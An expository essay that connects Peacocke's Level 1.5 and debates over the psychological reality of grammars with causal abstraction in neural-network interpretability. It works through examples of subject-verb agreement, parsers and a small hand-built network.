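# Causal abstraction and Peacocke's notion of the information a mechanism draws on

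## Fitting a grammar and being guided by one

A grammar is a finite set of rules or principles that fixes which sentences a language has and what structure each has. Linguists write grammars to describe languages such as English. Since the 1960s, linguists and philosophers have argued about whether speakers of a language in some sense know the rules of its grammar, or only talk in a way that the rules describe correctly.

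The same dispute now extends to neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, can sometimes show that a grammar is a causal abstraction of a network that produces fluent English, meaning that changes inside the network have the effects the grammar predicts. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has asked a different question, about mechanisms in general and at a level of explanation he numbers 1.5. He asks what information a mechanism draws on when it turns inputs into outputs. Showing that a grammar is a causal abstraction of a network does not obviously answer his question.

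### Subject-verb agreement

One rule of English is enough to work with. A verb in the present tense takes one form when its subject is singular and another when its subject is plural: *the key is on the table*, but *the keys are on the table*. Linguists call this subject-verb agreement. It looks trivial until other words come between the subject and the verb, as in

*The keys to the cabinet are on the table.*

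In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb must be *are* because the subject is *keys*. The noun nearest to the verb, *cabinet*, is singular but doesn't affect it. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use this example and call a noun like *cabinet* an "agreement attractor", meaning one that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. They also point out that the distance between subject and verb has no maximum. A speaker can always add another phrase (*the keys to the cabinet in the hall by the back door*), so a device that looks back over a fixed number of words will miss the subject in some sentences. To get the verb right every time, a device has to be sensitive to the structure of the sentence, in which *to the cabinet* modifies *keys* and the whole phrase is the subject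 of the verb.

Much cruder devices still do well. The policy "agree with the most recent noun" gives the right verb in *the keys are* and *the keys to the cabinets are*, but fails on the example sentence. Ordinary text contains few sentences on which it fails. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still gave the right verb form for about 95 per cent of the cases they drew from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the same kind of network was wrong in 40 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on which nouns it received. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a device contains anything like the agreement rule. It shows conformity, which is behaviour that fits the pattern a rule requires, whatever produces it.

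Errors are hard to interpret too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models become less accurate when an attractor intervenes, which may suggest that they rely on surface shortcuts instead of a general rule. But people make the same mistake, and few linguists would conclude that they lack the rule. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes an experiment in which speakers who heard or read the opening *the key to the cabinets* often continued with *are*.

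### Chomsky's claim and Quine's reply

The usual reason for not drawing that conclusion comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. His *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language on particular occasions, with its false starts and lapses of memory and attention. Someone who produces *the key to the cabinets are* has made a performance error and may still know the rule.

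Chomsky then claimed that every speaker's competence consists of having "mastered and internalized a generative grammar", by which he meant an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences. In his view, speakers are not aware of most of these rules and could not become aware of them, and what they report about their own language may be wrong. He compared the grammarian's task with the study of vision, where a theory has to account for both what people see and the mechanisms responsible, and what people say about their own vision is only evidence.

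Chomsky also warned against reading a generative grammar as a model of a speaker or a hearer. The grammar specifies what the speaker knows, and he left how speakers use that knowledge to a theory of performance. A grammar might derive the example sentence by joining *the keys* to *to the cabinet* and then adding the verb, but we can't infer from this the order in which a speaker puts the sentence together.

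The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, doubted that the claim had a clear sense. He imagined two English grammars, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined modern one, which allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Some Danish schoolboys learn English from the old grammar and others from the new one, and all of them end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, since both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Guiding, for Quine, is "a matter of cause and effect", and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers of English mostly cannot state the rules, so both grammars fit what they do, as the law of falling bodies fits a stone, but neither guides them.

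The parable illustrates a problem about evidence. If two grammars allow the same sentences, no list of sentences that speakers accept or reject can favour one over the other. In Quine's abstract example, one grammar divides a string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Similarly, in the example sentence, one grammar might treat *the keys* as a unit to which *to the cabinet* attaches, while another treats *keys to the cabinet* as a unit that combines with *the*. Both can require *are*. Quine thought it was useless to ask speakers which division is the real one, because the question has no clear meaning until somebody supplies a test for it. He did not rule out that a test might exist, perhaps in the transformations or inferences that speakers are ready to make, and he allowed that a suitable inquiry could convince him, but he wanted the criteria first.

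Quine's demand for criteria is harder to resist than his account of guidance. If guidance is cause and effect, it is not obvious why a person guided by a rule must be able to state it, since people cannot state many of the causes of their behaviour. Defenders of Chomsky's position use this point to argue that a speaker can have tacit knowledge of a rule, which is a state that the speaker cannot put into words but that carries the content of the rule (what the rule requires) and helps to cause the behaviour that fits it.

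The causal part of this definition separates tacit knowledge from conformity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates conformity with a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated physical equations describe the cyclist's movements, but the cyclist can stay upright without knowing any of them. Crediting English speakers with more than conformity requires an argument, because the simpler hypothesis is that the grammar only describes their speech. The part about words separates tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, in which a person or a program looks up a stored statement of the rule and applies it.

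Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the same three-way division to neural networks, following the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its behaviour may conform equally to a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and a rule about pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could show which rule describes the behaviour better, but it would not identify what inside the network is responsible. Attributing tacit knowledge to the network means making a claim about that inner structure, which yields predictions about what will happen when someone interferes with it.

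Philosophers still dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word. A child who says *the keys are* may have no concept of a subject or of a plural, and such concepts seem necessary for knowing, in the ordinary sense, that verbs agree with their subjects. Davies also noted that what people know tacitly is isolated from their other beliefs, so they cannot reason from it as they reason from the fact that Chicago is in Illinois. Neither point undermines the causal claim, because a state can carry content and help to produce speech whether or not it counts as knowledge.

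### Marr's three levels

Claims about what a mechanism does are easy to confuse with claims about how it does it. The standard way to separate them comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis in *Vision* (1982). He explained the levels using a supermarket cash register.

The top level specifies what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds rather than multiplies because the conditions shoppers expect a bill to meet define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods on the counter should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

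The middle level consists of a representation and an algorithm. A machine that adds must write its numbers in some form, and thirty-seven can be 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals or 100101 in binary. It must also follow some procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits and carrying one when the sum exceeds nine. The choice of notation affects the choice of procedure. Multiplying Roman numerals, for example, takes a different procedure from multiplying Arabic ones. But several procedures can work with the same notation.

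The bottom level is physical. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's circuits, with neurons instead of transistors. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) mentions another possibility, an adding machine that stores each digit as the position of a metal wheel with ten notches.

Each level leaves the one below it largely open, as it does for agreement. At the top level, the task is to take the beginning of a sentence and return the right form of the verb. One algorithm could build a complete tree for *the keys to the cabinet* and read off the number of its head noun. Another could go from left to right and store the number of any noun whose verb has not yet appeared. Either algorithm could run on neurons or on silicon.

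Chomsky's internalised grammar is hard to place among Marr's three levels. If the function is simply to sort good sentences from bad, two grammars that allow the same sentences have the same function, so they are identical at the top level. A description at the middle level must give a sequence of steps, and Chomsky denied that a grammar does this. Peacocke proposed Level 1.5 to fill the space in between. Marr's scheme does not rule out such an addition. McClamrock argues that the number of levels of organisation in a system must be discovered empirically, and that Marr's three are better understood as kinds of question one can ask about any level of organisation.

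### Weights, activations and layers

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, predicts what comes next. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe the process for readers without a technical background. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design that underlies most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second part, a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the running vector, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out. If h₀ is a token's starting vector and uₖ is the total that layer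 k adds, then after layer n the vector is

hₙ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

A final step turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model adds one token to the text and runs again to get the next.

The weights determine what each layer does to the vectors it receives. Training adjusts them on a vast amount of text until the model predicts well, after which they stay the same for every input. The activations are the vectors at each layer and position, and they change with the text. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the model predicts the verb from the vector at *cabinet*, the last word so far. That vector starts out as the vector for a singular noun. For the model to favour *are* because of *keys*, attention must carry something over from the earlier word. No programmer wrote this in, and individual weights do not correspond one by one to rules of English.

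Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network. Researchers still lack an account that a person can understand. But they can measure and alter every inner quantity of a network exactly, which people who study brains, economies or the weather cannot do with their subjects.

Reading an activation and changing it give different kinds of evidence. A researcher can read an activation by applying the model's final step to a vector from a middle layer and listing the closest tokens. This reveals information present in the vector, but later layers may overwrite it or not use it. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to intervene. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes *The Eiffel Tower is in* with *Paris* and *The Colosseum is in* with *Rome*.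 The researcher runs the Colosseum text again, but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to *Paris*, that activation was enough to produce that answer in that setting.

Quine looked for evidence beyond accepted sentences in what speakers would do when questioned. With a network, researchers can also look inside. Suppose they write the agreement rule as a causal model, a set of variables in which a function sets each variable's value from the values of others. One variable holds the number of the subject, another the form of the verb. Suppose they then find a state in a language model that plays the part of the subject variable. When they switch it from plural to singular while the network processes *The keys to the cabinet*, the network continues with *is* instead of *are*. The grammar now matches the network's inner causes and effects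 as well as its sentences, which nobody could establish by listening to the Danish schoolboys. This leaves open whether the network produces *are* because one of its states carries the information that the subject is plural, or whether the grammar only describes the network's workings well, as the equations of physics describe the cyclist's.

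## Peacocke's Level 1.5

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, placed Level 1.5 between Marr's levels of function and algorithm. A description at this level specifies the information that an algorithm draws on, but not the order of the steps or the form in which the device holds the information.

For subject-verb agreement, a Level 1.5 description could consist of the facts that the subject of the current sentence is plural and that a plural subject takes a plural verb in English. A device has to work out the number of the subject for each sentence, but it must already have the fact about English. Grammars consist of standing facts like that one. So a speaker draws on a grammar if and only if its rules are among the information that the speaker's mechanism brings to each new sentence.

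A device draws on a piece of information if it produces its output because it is in a state with that content, and the content is part of what explains the output. A language model may therefore encode whether a noun is singular or plural without drawing on that information, if no later layer uses the vector that carries it.

### Finer than the function

Two devices can give the same answers from different information. Imagine two machines that judge how far away a football is. Both receive the same pair of pictures from cameras mounted 11 centimetres apart, each with its sensor 20 millimetres behind the lens. The size machine uses the fact that footballs are 22 centimetres wide:

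distance = 20 mm × real width ÷ width in the picture.

The parallax machine has no information about footballs. It uses the gap between the cameras:

distance = 20 mm × gap between cameras ÷ shift between the two pictures.

A ball 4.4 metres away makes an image 1 millimetre wide, which shifts by half a millimetre from one picture to the other. The size machine computes 20 × 220 ÷ 1 and the parallax machine computes 20 × 110 ÷ 0.5, and both get 4,400 millimetres. They give the same result as long as every ball is a standard football. A toy ball half as wide at half the distance also makes an image 1 millimetre wide, so the size machine still gives 4.4 metres. Because the shift has doubled, the parallax machine correctly gives 2.2 metres.

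The toy ball also shows that the machines compute different functions, once we count every picture they could receive. Grammars supply pairs that no input can separate. Here is a small grammar for a fragment of English, in which the arrow means "may consist of", S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, PP a prepositional phrase, Det a determiner such as *the*, and sg and pl mark singular and plural:

- S → NP(sg) V(sg)
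- S → NP(pl) V(pl)
- NP(sg) → Det N(sg)
- NP(pl) → Det N(pl)
- NP(sg) → NP(sg) PP
- NP(pl) → NP(pl) PP
- PP → P NP(sg)
- PP → P NP(pl)

The grammar's short dictionary lists *the* as a Det, *to* as a P, *key* and *cabinet* as N(sg), *keys* and *cabinets* as N(pl), *rusts* as V(sg) and *rust* as V(pl). The grammar allows *the keys to the cabinet rust* and excludes *the keys to the cabinet rusts*.

We can replace the two rules that attach a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase with rules that attach it to the noun: N(sg) → N(sg) PP and N(pl) → N(pl) PP. The new grammar generates the same sentences, because in both versions a noun phrase is a determiner, then a noun, then any number of prepositional phrases. But the two grammars group words differently, as the grammars in Quine's example did, so mechanisms that draw on them use different information about which words form a unit.

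One might answer that the function was too thin. If the task is to return the structure of a sentence as well as a verdict on it, the two grammars define different functions, and Marr's top level already separates them. But a further rewriting escapes this reply. Let n and m each stand for either singular or plural, and write:

- S → NP(n) V(n)
- NP(n) → Det N(n)
- NP(n) → NP(n) PP
- PP → P NP(m)

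These four rules allow the same sentences as the original eight and assign them the same labelled structures. A device that draws on the four has the information that a verb takes the number of its subject, whichever number that is. A device that draws on the eight has separate information about singular and plural subjects, and no state that covers both as cases of a single principle. The difference would matter if the language gained a third number, such as Slovenian's dual, which is used for exactly two things. The four-rule device would need new words and one new value for n and m, and the eight-rule device would need four new rules as well. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies were mainly concerned with whether a mechanism has a general rule or only its instances, and they looked for the answer in the causes behind each case.

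### One grammar, two parsers

Level 1.5 is coarser than the algorithm because different procedures can draw on the same information. For example, Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, describes two standard parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a string of words. He points to the lines in each program that refer to a stored list of grammatical rules.

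The CYK algorithm bears the initials of John Cocke, Daniel Younger and Tadao Kasami, who found it separately in the late 1960s. It works from the bottom up. For each new word it looks up the word's category, then considers every stretch of words that ends there, beginning with the shortest. It tries each way of cutting the stretch in two, and whenever the categories of the two parts match the right-hand side of a rule, it writes the left-hand side into a table. For the six words of *the keys to the cabinet rust* there are 35 such cuts to try, and five of them succeed:

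| Stretch of words | Parts joined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the keys | Det + N(pl) | NP(pl) |
| the cabinet | Det + N(sg) | NP(sg) |
| to the cabinet | P + NP(sg) | PP |
| the keys to the cabinet | NP(pl) + PP | NP(pl) |
| the keys to the cabinet rust | NP(pl) + V(pl) | S |

When the parser reaches *rust*, it also tries to join the word to *the cabinet*, but this fails because the grammar has no rule that combines NP(sg) with V(pl).

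Jay Earley's algorithm of 1970 works from the top down. It begins with the goal of finding a sentence and uses the grammar to predict what a sentence could begin with, and then what that could begin with, until it reaches categories that single words can have. It reads a word, keeps the predictions that the word satisfies, and drops the rest. Whenever it completes a phrase, it returns to whatever prediction called for that phrase and moves it forward. On the same sentence it goes through these stages:

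| Word read | Phrases completed | What the grammar allows next |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | none | a determiner, for a singular or a plural subject |
| the | none | a singular or a plural noun |
| keys | *the keys*, NP(pl) | a plural verb or a preposition |
| to | none | a determiner |
| the | none | a singular or a plural noun |
| cabinet | *the cabinet*, NP(sg); *to the cabinet*, PP; *the keys to the cabinet*, NP(pl) | a plural verb or a preposition |
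| rust | the whole sentence, S | nothing |

The two procedures pass through different states. After *cabinet*, the Earley parser has a plural verb on its list of possible next words, while the CYK parser's table contains nothing about the verb until the verb arrives. The contrast is sharper on the ungrammatical string *the keys to the cabinet rusts*, which both parsers reject. The CYK parser finds the grammatical sentence *the cabinet rusts* and enters it in the table, although no rule can use it there. The Earley parser never builds that analysis, because no rule puts a sentence after a preposition, and it halts at *rusts*. A psychologist trying to explain why people write things like *the key to the cabinets are* would want to know which parser is closer to human processing.

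The two parsers do not differ at Level 1.5. Both use the information that a determiner and a plural noun make a plural noun phrase, that a plural noun phrase with a prepositional phrase added is still plural, and so on through the eight rules and the dictionary. If we delete the rule NP(pl) → NP(pl) PP from the stored list, neither parser can parse the sentence.

Computational linguists have a framework in which the division is explicit. In "parsing as deduction", Pereplyotchik explains, the rules of the grammar serve as axioms, and the parser derives theorems about the structure of the input. Write [B, i, k] for the statement that the words between positions i and k form a B. The CYK algorithm then has essentially one rule of inference:

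from [B, i, k] and [C, k, j], given the grammatical rule A → B C, infer [A, i, j].

Earley's algorithm makes different inferences. Its statements concern partly finished phrases, and a dot separates what the parser has found from what is outstanding. Its predicting step is:

from [A → α • B β, i, j], given the grammatical rule B → γ, infer [B → • γ, j, j].

In words, if a B has to come next, the parser starts looking for whatever a B may consist of. A Level 1.5 description lists the axioms, which both parsers share. The inference rules and the order in which a program applies them belong to Marr's middle level.

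The two parsers draw on the same information only because every rule in the grammar has exactly two categories on the right. Apart from dictionary entries, the basic CYK algorithm can use only rules of this form. Pereplyotchik's own sample grammar, adapted from a textbook, includes rules with one category on the right, such as NP → Pronoun. Earley's algorithm can use that grammar as it stands, but for the basic CYK algorithm a programmer would have to convert it into an equivalent grammar of the two-category form. The two parsers would then agree about every sentence while using different rules.

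### Explaining an output by what a state says

The Earley parser is ready for a plural verb after *the keys to the cabinet* because it holds a record that the subject is plural. This is a content-involving explanation because it accounts for the output by citing a state and what that state represents. A rival explanation refers only to hardware. Suppose the record consists of a 1 in a certain memory cell. An engineer could trace the electrical effects of that 1 to the output without mentioning subjects or verbs.

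The engineer's account is true, but it covers only machines built like this one. Another machine could represent plural with a 0, a word, or a pattern spread over a thousand cells, and it too would be ready for a plural verb if it recorded a plural subject and had the agreement rule. All these machines have a state with a certain content and a rule that applies to things with that content, so an explanation that covers them all has to mention the content. Both explanations can be right about one machine, although someone who doubts that content has a causal role will say that the 1 does the causing and "the subject is plural" is our label for it. A cash register, for example, can show 12 because its circuits settled in a certain state and also because 7 and 5 make 12.

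A grammatical description of a mechanism can be accurate without identifying the information the mechanism draws on. Psychologists who study reading have found that people who meet an ambiguous phrase tend to choose the analysis that adds the fewest new nodes, or branching points, to the sentence's tree diagram. This principle, called Minimal Attachment, uses a technical notion from syntax and predicts where readers will stumble. But as Pereplyotchik stresses, nobody seems to have suggested that readers' minds contain the principle. The same pattern could arise if adding a node takes time and readers settle on whichever analysis is ready first. The analysis with the fewest new nodes would then usually be chosen, even though no state in the reader encodes the rule "fewest nodes".

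An explanation of how people read questions can include both a principle that only describes their behaviour and a rule they may actually draw on. In *which key did you lose?*, the phrase *which key* is the object of *lose* but appears at the front. Linguists posit a gap after the verb, where the object would normally be. In 1989 the psycholinguist Marica de Vincenzi proposed that when readers come across a displaced phrase, they posit a gap at the first place the grammar permits one. Her principle can hold without readers having it in mind, even tacitly. But Pereplyotchik argues that their early predictions require information about where gaps may occur, since the displaced phrase alone does not reveal it. On his account, the grammar's facts about gaps help to produce the behaviour that de Vincenzi's principle only describes.

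The distinction is easy to miss because a sentence like "The system applies the rule S → NP(pl) V(pl)" can express either claim. It may mean that the system's transitions fit the rule. It may also mean that the system responds as it does because it is in a state with the rule's content, and only this second reading gives a Level 1.5 description.

### When a grammar is psychologically real

Peacocke applied Level 1.5 to Chomsky's claim about speakers in the chapter *When is a Grammar Psychologically Real?* (1989). He proposed that a rule of a grammar is psychologically real for a speaker when it states information that the mechanism behind the speaker's perception and understanding of the language draws on. In *Psychosyntax* (2017), Pereplyotchik counts the chapter among several attempts to defend Chomsky's approach by clarifying its concepts.

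The condition fits Chomsky's warning that a grammar is not a model of the speaker. A grammar can be psychologically real even if speakers never carry out its derivations in order, just as the eight rules are real for both parsers although neither goes through them from top to bottom. The condition also applies to each rule separately. A speaker's mechanism might draw on the agreement rules but not on a linguist's rules for prepositional phrases, in which case only part of the linguist's grammar is real for that speaker. The condition also gives some sense to asking which of two grammars that allow the same sentences is right for a native speaker, a question Quine thought empty. The right one states the information that the speaker's mechanism uses, although Quine would still ask how to test for this.

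Existing experiments partly test which structures speakers assign to sentences. Pereplyotchik reviews studies that use scalp electrodes to record small voltage changes as people read or listen. Neville and colleagues reported in 1991 that a sentence with an impossible word order, *the man admired Don's of sketch the landscape*, produced a negative voltage at the left front of the head about 125 milliseconds after the word *of*. A sentence with good syntax but a silly meaning, *the man admired Don's headache of the landscape*, produced a different response about 400 milliseconds after *headache*. In 2002 Hahne and Friederici tested German sentences that were wrong in both ways at once and found only the early response. So the brain reacts quickly to syntactic faults as such, and a syntactic fault can block the usual reaction to nonsense, but not vice versa.

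In a 1990 study by Bock and Loebell, participants read sentences aloud and then described pictures of someone giving something to somebody. After reading a sentence built like *IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store*, they were more likely to use the pattern *gave a toy to Oliver* and less likely to use *gave Oliver a toy*. The IBM sentence is about moving something to a place rather than giving it to someone, so shared meaning can hardly be the whole explanation. But the sentence and the description also share the word *to*, so structure alone may not explain the effect.

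These experiments are evidence that people represent the structure of particular sentences, but they do not show that people draw on rules, as Peacocke's condition requires. Pereplyotchik fills this gap by arguing from the available models. He surveys the psychologically plausible parsers, finds that each one consults a grammar to build its structures, and concludes that every parser needs an internally represented grammar. His survey includes both conventional programs and connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks. The conclusion holds only if "represented" covers grammars that a system represents implicitly, without containing a list of rules. This makes the conclusion safer but less informative, because we then need to know what distinguishes a system that implicitly represents a rule from one whose workings merely fit it.

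### Objections and Peacocke's later work

Peacocke's proposal quickly drew criticism. *Mind and Language* published the paper in summer 1986 and ended that year's volume with three commentaries by Scott Soames, Stephen Schiffer and James Higginbotham, all titled *Peacocke on Explanation in Psychology* (1986). Peacocke's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a set of replies in the same issue.

Soames had already asked, in a 1984 article, why linguistics should deal with psychological notions. According to Pereplyotchik, he and later Michael Devitt raised the possibility that a grammar simply marks off the well-formed sounds and inscriptions of a language. A linguist could then describe English exactly without making any claim about English speakers. Level 1.5 is compatible with this view. The eight-rule grammar may describe its fragment of English correctly even if no speaker draws on it, and Peacocke's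 condition adds what would have to be true for the grammar to be real in a speaker's mind. The objection is a bigger problem for Chomsky's stronger position that linguistics is about the grammar in a speaker's mind.

Boucher and Gold (2002), in *A computational approach to linguistic knowledge*, read the 1986 paper differently. They group Peacocke with Evans and Davies as philosophers who credit people with tacit knowledge of a theory when their dispositions correspond to its axioms. They say this approach moves attention from mental representation to observable behaviour and is silent about the underlying states. If they were right, Level 1.5 would add little to a description of what speakers do. But the machines that judged distance had the same dispositions towards every standard football and still used different information, and no sentence distinguishes the grammar with four rules from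 the one with eight. Since Level 1.5 distinguishes these cases, it has to be about the states that produce the behaviour. Boucher and Gold do have a point about how those states are realised, because saying that a mechanism draws on a rule leaves open whether the rule is written down in it.

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Devitt denies that speakers represent the rules of their language, and he separates the rules that govern the structure of sentences from the rules by which a mind processes them. Compiling the grammar into the Earley parser illustrates the problem. The stored list disappears, and each rule becomes a piece of code that runs when the parser predicts a certain kind of phrase, but the parser goes through the same stages as before. Pereplyotchik would say that it still draws on the information that a plural noun phrase may contain a prepositional phrase. He argues against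 Devitt that an algorithm can draw on implicit representations as data, and that a representation has its content because of the role it plays. Peacocke's definition requires that a state with the rule's content help to explain the output, but it does not require stored sentences. A piece of code devoted to the rule is a fair candidate for such a state, although someone who insists on stored sentences would say that the compiled parser merely behaves as if it had the rule.

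In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras raises a problem for the appeal to roles. If knowing a grammar tacitly means being in a computational state that plays a certain functional role, Balcarras argues, then any system that meets the conditions for one grammar also meets them for many others that disagree with it, so there is no single grammar the system knows. For example, if we swap the labels "singular" and "plural" throughout the eight rules and the dictionary, the parser's inner transitions fit the relabelled grammar as well as they fitted the original, although one grammar classes *keys* as plural and the other classes it as singular.

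Peacocke has an answer for that case. In work from the 1990s, including *Content, Computation and Externalism* (1994), he held that the contents of psychological states depend partly on the thinker's relations to the external world. A state that typically arises when a speaker hears about several keys, and that leads the speaker to talk about several keys, more plausibly means "plural" than "singular". This answer extends less clearly to grammars that divide the same words differently. The speaker is looking at the same keys and cabinet whether the grammar treats *the keys* or *keys to the cabinet* as a unit, so differences between such grammars can show up only in the mechanism.

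Peacocke later extended the general idea from grammar to concepts. In a 1998 paper he introduced implicit conceptions, which are states with content that guide a person's use of a concept even if the person cannot say what the content is. Newton and Leibniz, for instance, reasoned successfully about limits long before mathematicians had a satisfactory definition of a limit. Peacocke returned to the notion in *Truly Understood* (2008), which argues, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that truth and reference must play a crucial part in explaining what it is to grasp a concept. The book's fourth chapter draws on the earlier material to fit implicit conceptions into that account.

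Peacocke's later notion of an implicit conception strengthens the reply to people who think that a state nobody can put into words is too remote from thought to count as knowledge. An implicit conception helps to explain why someone's judgements are reasonable, as well as why they occur. *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions. Reply to Christopher Peacocke* presents the notion as a way to explain conduct that is rational although the person does not arrive at it by straightforward inference. A speaker's rejection of *the keys to the cabinet rusts* partly fits that description. It is correct and not arbitrary, yet few speakers could give a reason beyond "it sounds wrong". But it is doubtful whether subject-verb agreement is a matter of rationality in the way that reasoning about mathematical limits is, since the rule might have been different and people would have been no less reasonable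 for following it.

According to the same reply, on Peacocke's account we discover implicit conceptions by treating a thinker's practices as having a certain representational content. For grammar, this brings back the problem of the Danish schoolboys, since we cannot choose between two equivalent grammars from practice alone. Level 1.5 claims are about what produces the practice, so testing them requires examining the mechanism.

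## Causal abstraction and how it is tested

The theory of causal abstraction specifies what it takes for a neural network and a simpler model, such as a grammar, to match.

### Causal models and interventions

In a causal model, a variable's mechanism is the function that fixes its value. For openings like *the keys to the cabinet*, a causal model of agreement could have four variables:

- N1, the number of the first noun
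- N2, the number of the second noun
- S, the number of the subject, which copies N1
- V, the form of the verb, which is *are* if S is plural and *is* if S is singular

To run the model, we fix the inputs N1 and N2 and work out the rest. For *the keys to the cabinet*, N1 is plural and N2 is singular, so S is plural and V is *are*.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If we set S to singular while the model runs on *the keys to the cabinet*, V becomes *is*, although N1 is still plural. Interventions can distinguish models that give the same output for every sentence. In a second model, V might depend directly on N1, while S copies N1 but affects nothing. This model also produces the right verb for every sentence, but V stays *are* when we set S to singular.

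A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each unit, meaning each individual number in its activations. In a simple network, a unit's mechanism multiplies each number in the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the simpler model H, for high-level. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues relate them by two translations. The translation τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and the translation ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. In the broadest sense, H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

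τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into a state of the simpler model. Alternatively, the researcher can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the simpler model. Causal abstraction requires both procedures to produce the same state.

Giving a model an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the condition includes ordinary behaviour. But not every change to the network needs a counterpart. If two units together encode the subject's grammatical number, setting only one of them has no counterpart in the grammar, so ω leaves it out.

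The alignment map assigns the network's inner states to values of the simpler model's variables. Inputs and outputs usually have an obvious interpretation, but researchers have to find the map for the states in between. One way is to run both models on the same inputs. If some units are in a certain state whenever S is plural, researchers label that state "plural". If two inputs put the units in the same state but give S different values, that state would need two labels, so S does not match those units.

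### A network that compares comparisons

One example is a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. Someone sees two shapes and two faces and says whether the pairs are related in the same way. The answer is yes if both pairs are alike (two squares, two smiling faces) or both are unlike (a circle and a square, a smile and a frown), and no otherwise. The obvious solution is a circuit with three variables. B1 records whether the shapes are alike, B2 records whether the faces are alike, and C is "yes" if B1 and B2 have the same value.

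The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for the shapes (0 for a circle, 1 for a square), and x₃ and x₄ for the faces (0 for a frown, 1 for a smile). The first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The second layer also has four:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄.

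The output is y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄), where 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no.

We align B1 with the units h₁ and h₂. If the shapes are alike, both units are 0. If they are unlike, one of the units is 1, and which one depends on the order of the shapes. So the alignment maps (0, 0) to "alike" and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "unlike". We align B2 with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The units in the second layer have no counterpart in the circuit.

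To test this alignment, we use an interchange intervention, which runs a system on one input while giving an inner state the value it takes on another. The first input is the base and the second is the source. Take two squares, a smile and a frown as the base, and a circle, a square and two frowns as the source:

| Run | Inputs x₁ to x₄ | First layer | Second layer | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
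| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

Both ordinary runs output "no", but the run with the swap outputs "yes", as the circuit predicts. B1 takes the value "unlike" from the source and B2 keeps "unlike" from the base, so the two comparisons agree. If the swap had merely carried over the source's answer, the output would have been "no".

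In so small a network we can prove that every such swap works. The second layer receives the first only through the sums u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₃ + h₄, each of which is 0 for a pair that is alike and 1 for a pair that is unlike. The output is therefore

y = ReLU(|u − v| − 0.99(u + v)).

This is 0 when u and v are both 0, 0.01 when only one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1, because ReLU turns −1.98 into 0. These values match the circuit's answers, whichever inputs u and v came from. The full version by Geiger and colleagues uses three shapes and has 81 possible inputs. It allows 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, with one source for each comparison. Their code confirms that the network and the circuit agree in every case.

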